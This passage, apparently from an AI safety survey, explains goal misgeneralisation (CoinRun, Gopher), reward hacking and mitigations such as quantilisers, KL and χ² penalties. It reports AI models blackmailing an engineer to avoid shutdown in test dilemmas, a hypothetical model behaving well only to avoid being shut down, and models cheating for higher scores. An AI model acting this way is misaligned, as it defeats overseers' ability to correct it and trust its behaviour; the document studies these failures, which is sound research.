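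In Go, increasing KataGo's search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million steps per move, reduced the adversary's win rate only from 97.3 to 72 per cent. Even at the lower setting, KataGo was far better than any human player, so general skill did not remove the weakness. Training against attacks helped more, even with less search, and the GPT-Red results suggest that it can work much better on a larger scale.

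On this evidence, more capable agents have a smaller gap between average and worst-case performance, but the gap remains. Developers also have to search for the worst cases deliberately, and how well this works depends on how varied the attacks are and whether the agent learns a general lesson from them. KataGo trained on many rings and still lost to new ones, even though a human beginner can learn to defend against them from a simple explanation.

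## When skill survives a change of setting but the intended goal does not

A Go program that falls for a ring attack still plays to win but loses because it misjudges the position. An agent can also fail in a new setting because it pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, even though it plans and avoids obstacles as well as it did in training.

### Two kinds of robustness

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposes treating robustness as two separate quantities, one for whether a system's capabilities carry over to a new setting and one for whether its goal still matches the intended one. Researchers usually use a single quantity, how much of its performance a system keeps outside its training conditions. That measure can't distinguish a system that has lost its capabilities from one that keeps them but pursues a different goal, because both may score equally badly on the intended objective.

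*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that lost its skill in one new setting and kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal in another. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. With its view turned upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. With a partner that always took a wrong order, it navigated skilfully but followed the partner from one penalty to the next, even though its observations included its past rewards. It scored far below zero, whereas an agent that acts at random usually scores 0 or 1.

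A simple model shows when skill does harm. Suppose an agent picks whichever of n options best serves its own goal, with a larger n representing more skill. Each option's value under that goal and its true value are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in the new setting their correlation is ρ. The true value of the agent's choice then averages ρ times the expected maximum of n draws, which is 1.54 for ten options and 3.24 for a thousand. If ρ is −0.5, the true value averages −0.77 with ten options and −1.62 with a thousand, whereas an agent that had lost its skill and chose at random would average zero. If ρ is 0.5, more skill still helps. In training ρ was close to 1, so every gain in skill looked like an improvement.

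Mikulik concludes that more robustness is not always good, and that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in new situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies this to an agent that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. Improving the world model makes the agent less likely to blunder, but if the reward model is biased, it also makes the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

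Mikulik says there is no agreed way to measure how well an agent's skill, or its pursuit of the intended goal, survives a change of setting. One reader suggested inferring the agent's goal from its behaviour in the new setting, then measuring how much training a fresh system needs to pursue that goal equally well. This would measure competence separately from the intended goal, but only if researchers can infer the agent's goal reliably.

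### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the best-known demonstration. It used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes.

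The researchers then placed the coin at random in each level. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Because the agent would sometimes hit the coin by accident, they calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agent hit the coin more often than that, so the coin had some influence on it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

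When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. An agent that always ran to the end would miss the coin in at most 2 per cent of the training levels, and so lose no more than 0.2 points out of 10 on average. Without the randomised levels, running to the end and going for the coin earned exactly the same reward, so the reward did not favour either.

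Sometimes the remedy requires more variety in training. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the region where the cheese could appear, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The variety also has to be of the right kind. The 100,000 original CoinRun levels had different layouts, which taught the agent to navigate, but the coin was at the end of every level. Designers can easily add levels with the coin elsewhere once they know what the agent has confused with it.

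### What the agent had learned instead

"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" both explain the agent's behaviour in CoinRun. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The agent's critic, which learns alongside the policy to predict future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these values. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run. Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

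Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent were heading for some goal with the probability if it were following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. In a small grid, a path to the wrong place had a probability of about e^(−14) under the first explanation and e^(−30) under the second, so the test classed it as goal-directed. A mostly random path had probabilities of about e^(−72) and e^(−69), and the test gave only a 7 per cent chance that the agent was pursuing a goal. The test requires a list of every goal the agent might have, which Langosco and colleagues accept is impractical in complex environments.

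Sometimes the designers haven't settled what the right goal is. In a third experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this choice was a mistake depends on which the designers wanted.

### A language model that asks for the value of 6

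A model trained without reinforcement learning can also keep its skill in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for the values of the two unknowns and then giving the answer. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. When it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8.

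Gopher could do the arithmetic, and its instructions were to give the answer once the value of every variable was known. But all ten examples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question, then answer". The unnecessary question is harmless here, and the researchers designed the task to produce it. The error shows that correct examples can leave a goal ambiguous even when the instructions state it.

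*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar result from further training. The training questions were multiple-choice, and the correct answer was always in position A. Every label was right, but the models learned to choose position A. Continued training on unbiased questions reversed the change, though unevenly.

### Why the reward can be right and the behaviour wrong

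In specification gaming, the unwanted behaviour earns a high reward, as circling in the lagoon did in the boat race. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns nothing under the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues distinguish incorrect feedback from feedback that is consistent with more than one goal. Scoring the new behaviour with the original reward can help tell the two cases apart. A high score suggests a fault in the reward, while a low score suggests a fault in what the agent learned from it.

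This test is hard to run when the reward came from people's judgements. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It may have been trained mainly on innocent questions and learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded such advice, which would make the feedback the problem. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers. The model's output is consistent with both explanations.

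*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can also occur together. Developers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the system may then learn a goal that differs even from the specified one. Correcting the reward would fix only part of such a failure.

Behaviour in training may not reveal which goal a system has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both strategies are optimal in training, and they differ only on inputs where the engineer would be wrong. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme version with two very capable models. One does the task as intended, while the other has a different goal but behaves well because it knows its developers might otherwise shut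 it down. They behave identically in training, so no score based on that behaviour alone could favour the model with the intended goal.

An agent can also change the setting through its own behaviour (policy-induced shift). In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. The reward was correct throughout. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing.

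### How a training history shapes later goals

These examples show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not which goal it will learn. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples provide little evidence of how common it is. Brown and Young (2026) studied the question more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Twelve agents had a single goal, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then another. Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

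The agents had not been trained to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed the agent would prefer A to B with probability σ(score(A) − score(B)). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

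The agents followed shape more than colour, and they still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. These were small networks in simple mazes, but the findings suggest that a developer can't predict a system's behaviour in a new setting from its last stage of training alone.

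Developers also train language models in stages, and there is some evidence of the same effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the model should behave before giving them examples of good behaviour. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had trained on first.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

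Anthropic encountered this problem when its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while the tests had the model act on its own with software tools. They think the model responded to this unfamiliar setting by falling back on what it had learned from internet text about how AI systems behave in stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

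Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on similar dilemmas, but about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation helped surprisingly little. Examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. So did a small set of conversations in which the assistant advised a user who faced a dilemma, even though the assistant never had to act. The table gives the average rate of misaligned actions in three tests of Claude Sonnet 4.

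| Additional training | Text used (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons and more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users about their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on these tests but differed elsewhere. In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice behaved best overall, while direct training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on the measures held back from training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Direct training improved the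 test score more than the behaviour the test was meant to measure, so the test became a worse guide to that behaviour.

The quality of the explanations mattered. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 per cent instead of about 1. In a separate experiment, training on stories of AI systems behaving well and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

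These results come from older models, and Anthropic was testing its own methods. They don't show that Claude had learned a single wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did, because falling back on habits from earlier training may produce different behaviour in each new situation. They also don't show that the problem is solved. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly. His view is compatible with these results if most training changes behaviour only in narrow contexts and a few kinds of data change it more broadly.

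Models from different developers still vary widely. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in 35 scenarios where an agent's goals or continued operation might come under threat. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took misaligned actions in 62.1 per cent of cases on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. Kutasov and colleagues state that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 trained on their dilemmas resembling the tests, so that data can't explain Sonnet 4.6's result. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6, and neither result measures how these models behave in very different situations.

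### Coherent pursuit or inconsistent error

A high rate of misaligned actions may mean that a model consistently pursues something its developers didn't want, or that its behaviour is erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these possibilities by running a model many times on the same task and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

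Bias is how far an agent's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Suppose one agent always stops 10 steps beyond the coin, while another stops 10 steps beyond it half the time and 10 steps short of it the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

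Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. The same was true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks became better at aiming for the right point before they could reliably reach it.

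Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system coherently pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the share of error due to variance is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. A model with almost no error still counts as very incoherent if most of that error is variance. A commenter adds that a good poker player would count as incoherent too, because varying one's play can be the best strategy. In the discussion, one of the hot mess paper's authors agreed that the paper had overstated the implications for superintelligence and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for the measure. Another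 author said that a model whose wrong goals differ from run to run would still be safer than one whose wrong goal stays the same.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions whether the correlation between longer reasoning and more varied answers shows that reasoning makes models erratic. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long argument could support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, whatever the model.

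Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a perfectly coherent model can also give varied answers if a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 short questions meant to exclude both explanations, asked each one 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave answers equivalent to only 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed Hägele and colleagues' data and found that most standard measures of consistency improved with model size.

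They don't claim to have proved that leading models are coherent, since their test detects only glaring contradictions. It also used short questions, while Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency in long tasks, so both results could be right.

Models that researchers had trained on one narrow kind of material to study misalignment did much worse on the same test. Their answers were spread over 1.1 to 2.3 times as many positions as those of ordinary models. One had been trained on individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, and earlier researchers had described it as adopting Hitler's persona. But it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was. Such models may therefore be poor stand-ins for a system that coherently pursues a wrong goal.

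If capable models do pursue wrong goals coherently, the strong form of the claim that optimisation amplifies error applies to them. Greater skill makes the outcome worse wherever the learned goal conflicts with the true objective. The failure also recurs on every run, so comparing runs would not reveal it. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time on tasks where they acted consistently across runs, and only 41 to 65 per cent where they didn't. Disagreement between runs is a useful warning of ordinary mistakes, but the CoinRun agent would pass such a check because it runs past the coin every time.

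If failures are mostly inconsistent, greater skill does not steer a system towards bad outcomes in the same way, and averaging several attempts reduces the error. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that variance falls in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, though averaging can't undo an action such as deleting a file. They believe their tasks had essentially correct objectives. When the objective is badly specified, they expect consistent error to make up most of the total as models become more capable, because the models get better at achieving exactly what the objective rewards.

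Selection can also turn inconsistent errors into consistent ones. Suppose a model has no lasting goal of cheating but cheats at random in 1 per cent of its attempts at a task, and that cheating earns the highest score. A majority vote among 100 attempts would almost certainly discard the cheating attempts. A system that keeps the highest-scoring of the 100 would choose a cheating attempt 63 per cent of the time, and with 500 attempts it would do so 99 per cent of the time.

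## Methods that limit the amplification and what they cost

Keeping the highest-scoring of many attempts can turn an occasional cheat into a regular one. Designers can reduce this risk by selecting less strongly, steering the search away from unfamiliar options, or correcting the evaluator while training continues. Each method reduces performance or requires more computing power or human labour, and most of their guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

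### Stopping early

Under Gao and colleagues' formulas for overoptimisation, stopping too early loses less of the possible gain in the gold score than stopping too late by the same factor. In reinforcement learning, a developer who stops at half the best distance from the initial model gets 85 per cent of the largest possible gain, while one who continues to twice the best distance gets 61 per cent. For best-of-n sampling, the figures are 75 per cent and zero.

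Developers can't easily tell where the peak is, because the proxy score keeps rising after it. They can ask people to compare the current model's answers with the original model's at intervals, but 400 comparisons measure a win rate only to within about 5 percentage points, so training could pass a gentle peak unnoticed. A sudden drop, like those in some of Pan and colleagues' environments, would be obvious but might happen between two checks. A second reward model would be cheaper than people, but if it was trained on the same data, its score may keep rising too.

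### What a KL penalty holds back

Wang and colleagues set out the standard training objective, in which the KL penalty has a weight, w. Under the policy that maximises this objective, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(V/w), where V is the answer's reward.

Suppose that the original model would write some kind of gibberish once in 10¹⁵ answers, and that the reward model scores it 26 points above ordinary answers, about the gap between the optimised gibberish and GPT-5's answers in the experiment described earlier. If w is 1, the gibberish becomes about 200 billion times as likely relative to ordinary answers, but still makes up only 0.02 per cent of the new model's answers. If w is 0.5, the factor is about 4 × 10²², and almost every answer is gibberish. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but the example shows how much can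 depend on the weight.

The penalty suppresses unusual good answers as strongly as unusual bad ones. An excellent solution that the original model would write once in 10¹⁵ answers stays rare unless its reward is extremely high. The penalty offers little protection when the reward model overrates common answers, and it can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

The original model may also be a poor standard of safety, since it only imitates the people whose behaviour the developers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) discusses this problem for an imitator that averages over several possible models of a person. Suppose the imitator assigns 99 per cent probability to a model in which the person never takes some action, and 1 per cent to a model in which the person takes it a tenth of the time. It then gives the action a probability of 0.001. A policy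 that always takes the action has a KL divergence from the imitator of only 6.9 nats, although its divergence from a person who never takes it would be infinite.

The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible model of the person. In the example that probability is zero, so the penalty rules out the action. If the imitator includes enough models, the penalty is at least as strong as one based on the trusted person's actual behaviour. But an imitator that is uncertain about everything may give every action a probability of zero, and the system then has to ask a person for help because no action is allowed. The paper acknowledges that this continuing need for oversight may be a significant drawback.

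### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more direct limit on optimisation, called a quantiliser. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that human traders make, ranks the actions by their proxy score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a full optimiser restricted to actions the traders might take.

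The guarantee holds because a quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If that distribution gives an action probability D, the quantiliser gives it D/q if it falls inside the top fraction, zero if it falls outside, and something in between if it falls on the boundary. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability multiplied by its harm, so it too can grow by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.01 the factor is 100, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. If a human trade has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a market crash, the quantiliser's trade has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, even if its proxy doesn't account for crashes.

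In the earlier example with 1,000 options, the score was correct for all but one, which scored 20 but was worth −50. The table shows the effect of q in that example if the trusted distribution gives every option the same probability.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.001 | 20 | −50 |

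The average proxy error over all the options was 0.07, and each true value in the table, before rounding, equals the score minus 0.07/q. If the designer knows this average error and knows that the proxy never scores an option below its true value, they know that the true value can fall short of the score by at most 0.07/q. The designer can therefore find a good q without knowing which option is faulty.

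No other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher average score. All the harm might come from a single action, so any such strategy cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely. The quantiliser raises the likelihood of the highest-scoring actions to this limit. Best-of-n sampling comes close, because it makes no action more than n times as likely. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantiliser with q = 0.01 averages 2.67.

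### When the guarantee is worth little

A factor of 100 is reassuring only if the trusted distribution is very safe. If human traders cause a crash in 1 per cent of their trades, the limit on the crash rate for q = 0.01 is 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. MIRI also reports that quantilisers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Repeated choices also weaken the protection. Over 10,000 independent trades, a risk of one in a million per trade adds up to about 1 per cent, while a risk of one in 10,000 adds up to 63 per cent. When harm requires several steps, the factor of 100 can apply at each one. Suppose a disaster follows only if a trader makes three particular choices in a row, and people make each of them 1 per cent of the time. A person would make all three with a probability of one in a million, but a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would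 make them every time if they had the highest scores.

The designer can avoid this by quantilising over complete plans instead of single steps, which keeps the factor at 100 for the whole plan. The optimisation is then much weaker, because q = 0.01 provides only 6.6 bits of selection for all the steps combined.

A quantiliser might also delegate its task to a full optimiser, as people sometimes delegate their work. If such delegation is rare enough in the trusted distribution, the quantiliser will rarely do it either. But we have no particular reason to expect the systems a quantiliser builds to be quantilisers themselves.

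### How quantilisers did in practice

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) covers the case where the proxy can also underrate actions. If it can underrate them by at most c, the guaranteed value falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. In the example with 1,000 options, allowing underestimates of up to 0.1 lowers the guaranteed value at q = 0.01 from 4.0 to −5.9. The guarantee weakens because underestimates of some actions can offset large overestimates of others in the average error, and the quantiliser tends to choose the overrated actions.

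If the proxy can underrate or overrate an action by any amount, only imitation has any guarantee. If the proxy can underrate an action by any amount but overrate it by at most a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantiliser between the two.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies, using recordings of people playing. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so an agent trained on the proxy fell over. In another, a car in a valley had to reach a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded being further to the right, so the agent stayed on the right-hand hill. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

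The quantilisers did better than the full optimiser in all three tasks. But only one of them, with q = 0.01 on the hopping robot, clearly beat simple imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, which was one of those two, so the guarantee didn't predict where the method would help.

Quantilisers also need a lot of data. The robot task had 3,835 recordings, so a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could learn from 38 of them. The pinball game had 380, which would leave four. A system that has to learn its trusted distribution from examples may therefore copy the selected ones badly, and the bound doesn't cover these errors.

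### Conservative estimates

A conservative method lowers each option's score according to how uncertain the evaluator's estimate is, whereas a quantiliser treats every action in its trusted distribution alike, regardless of that uncertainty.

Suppose an evaluator gives each option x a score V(x) that is wrong by at most b(x), and the system picks the option with the highest V(x) − b(x). The pick's true value is at least this reduced score, which is at least as high as the reduced score of the best option, x*. That score is at most 2b(x*) below the true value of x*, so the pick is worth at most 2b(x*) less than the best option. If the system picked the highest V(x) instead, the shortfall could be up to twice the largest error on any option, which might be very large for options outside the data.

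For example, a familiar plan might score 8 with a possible error of 1, and an unfamiliar one 12 with a possible error of 6. Subtracting the possible errors gives 7 and 6, so the system chooses the familiar plan. If both original scores were right, this caution makes the outcome 4 points worse.

In offline reinforcement learning, the same idea stops overrated actions from spreading inflated values to earlier situations. But underestimates can build up too, and a very cautious agent may do no better than the behaviour it learned from. The guarantee also fails if b(x) is too small for some strange option, and a strong search will find such an option if it scores highly enough.

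### Ensembles and their shared errors

Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. They then use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If five models each overrate 1 per cent of answers and their errors are independent, all five overrate the same answer only once in 10 billion cases. But if the models all share half of their errors, the rate is 0.5 per cent, and adding more models that share those errors won't reduce it.

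Averaging has a similar limit. If the errors of k models have variance s² and correlation ρ, the error of their average has variance s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With a correlation of 0.5, five models cut the variance by 40 per cent, and adding more can never cut it by more than half. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons will probably share many errors. A search can also target all the models at once, and Goodfellow and colleagues fooled twelve image classifiers together this way.

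Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested an ensemble on language models in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. A 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward, and an 8-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward. Training with the ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the starting policy. The test doesn't settle how well a large ensemble would work, because the proxy was very small and the ensemble was a baseline for the paper's own method. But the small gain is consistent with the ensemble's models sharing most of their errors.

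### Penalising unfamiliar situations

A KL penalty usually compares the actions of two policies in the same situation, but small differences in an agent's actions can add up to a large difference in the situations it reaches. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a system that controls insulin doses, with a proxy that rewards saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original policy in its actions, but its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

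They therefore penalise differences in how often the new and original policies visit each combination of situation and action, measured by the χ² divergence. For each combination, one squares the new policy's frequency and divides by the original policy's frequency. The divergence is the sum of the results minus 1. It grows much more than KL divergence when something rare becomes common. In the earlier example where KL penalties failed, training raised the frequency of some enormously overrated answers from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The KL divergence was 0.15 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100,000.

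Their guarantee applies to a proxy that has a correlation of r with the true reward under the original policy. If the gains in true and proxy reward are measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

This is because the proxy equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy can gain at most √χ² from the remainder, so any larger proxy gain must come partly from the true reward.

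Suppose a policy gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If r is 0.8, the true reward is guaranteed to have improved if χ² is below 2.8. If r is 0.3, the guarantee requires χ² to be below 1.1. No policy can make this gain with χ² below 1, so with a weak proxy, improvement is guaranteed only over a very narrow range of χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the true reward was short journey times and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the slip roads to keep motorway traffic moving freely. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better.

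| Environment | Original policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
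| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

In the insulin task, the χ² penalty produced 86 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward produced, while the KL penalty produced none. In pandemic control, the χ² penalty produced only 11 per cent, so avoiding unfamiliar situations meant giving up most of the possible benefit. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, penalising visits is the same as penalising answers, and χ² did only slightly better than KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more for language-model agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

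Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, so the results show the best the penalty can achieve. A developer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way.

### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

Liu and colleagues build on this method by optimising for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. With rewards measured in standard deviations as before, the worst case is

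r × (gain in proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

This is a more accurate lower limit than Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, but the two become positive at the same point, so they guarantee improvement for the same policies. The new formula's advantage is that training can optimise the worst case directly.

The policies Liu and colleagues trained this way had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and remained competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose the r that gave the best worst-case result, which doesn't require access to the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin, but the actual correlations could be lower. A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did better when the features were right, but lost its advantage when the true reward used others.

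Both methods need to estimate how often each policy visits each situation, and they do this with an additional neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained this network too little, so the resulting policies still visited some situations that the original policy never did. More training reduced these visits but took more computing time. In the pandemic and insulin tasks the network detected no such visits, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.

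These visits matter because the worst possible reward has no lower limit in a situation the original policy never reaches. Liu and colleagues left runs with such visits out of their worst-case averages and reported the share of visits separately. The averages therefore describe how robust a policy is in situations the original policy reaches, and they have to be judged alongside that share.

### Training the evaluator on its own mistakes

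Restricting the search leaves the evaluator's errors in place. A developer can instead search for outputs that fool the reward model, label them as bad and retrain the model on them. Labelling is easy when anyone can see the failure, as with scrambled text or a solution that contains no mathematics. It takes much more work when an expert has to find the flaw in a plausible proof.

The experiments with KataGo and GPT-Red suggest that such training reduces errors without eliminating them. As in Go, a fair test requires a new attack on the evaluator after training ends, ideally using a different search method.

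Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, as it did for the classifier that ignored a faint but useful measurement. Similarly, a reward model that learns to ignore faint signs of quality may become worse at choosing between two good answers.

### Fresh labels on current outputs

When people judge the current policy's outputs, an error that optimisation exploits becomes easier to find because it affects more of those outputs. If an overrated kind of answer appears once in 1,000 outputs, people have to check about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Once training has raised its frequency to 10 per cent, they need to check only 29 for the same chance.

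Each additional round of labelling probably helps less than the one before. In the earlier calculation based on Gao and colleagues' formula, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from ten to twenty. A developer might get much of the benefit from a few rounds, but only if people notice the errors. New labels don't help when people prefer a confident falsehood or can't tell that a program is faulty.

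Researchers disagree about whether regular relabelling removes the need for a robust evaluator. Some argue that a reward model only has to be accurate for the current policy's outputs, since people will correct it before the policy moves much further. On this view, a fragile evaluator just needs more labels, and larger models have so far needed fewer. Others reply that corrections may generalise poorly, and that the number of labels could become enormous if each correction fixes only one variation of an exploit, as happened with KataGo's rings.

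One proposal is to undo the effects of each mistake in the reward model. Developers would train the policy for a while, collect human judgements of its new outputs and update the reward model. They would then return the policy to its earlier state and repeat the training with the corrected rewards. The final policy would keep no behaviour it learned from rewards that people had since corrected, but the developers would have to run some of the training several times.

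Automatic updates avoid the cost of human labels. Huang and colleagues, who trained a reward model on its own scores, say that fully retraining one at every step would take far too much computing power. Their method's gain on AlpacaEval 2 shrank to between 2.9 and 6.1 per cent after a correction for answer length, so some of the original gain may have come from longer answers.

Without outside labels, such updates can also reinforce a mistake. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may develop the same blind spots.

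### How much each scheme relies on the evaluator

The table compares the methods. The third column gives the condition that each one most depends on.

| Method | Guarantee or measured result | What has to hold | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
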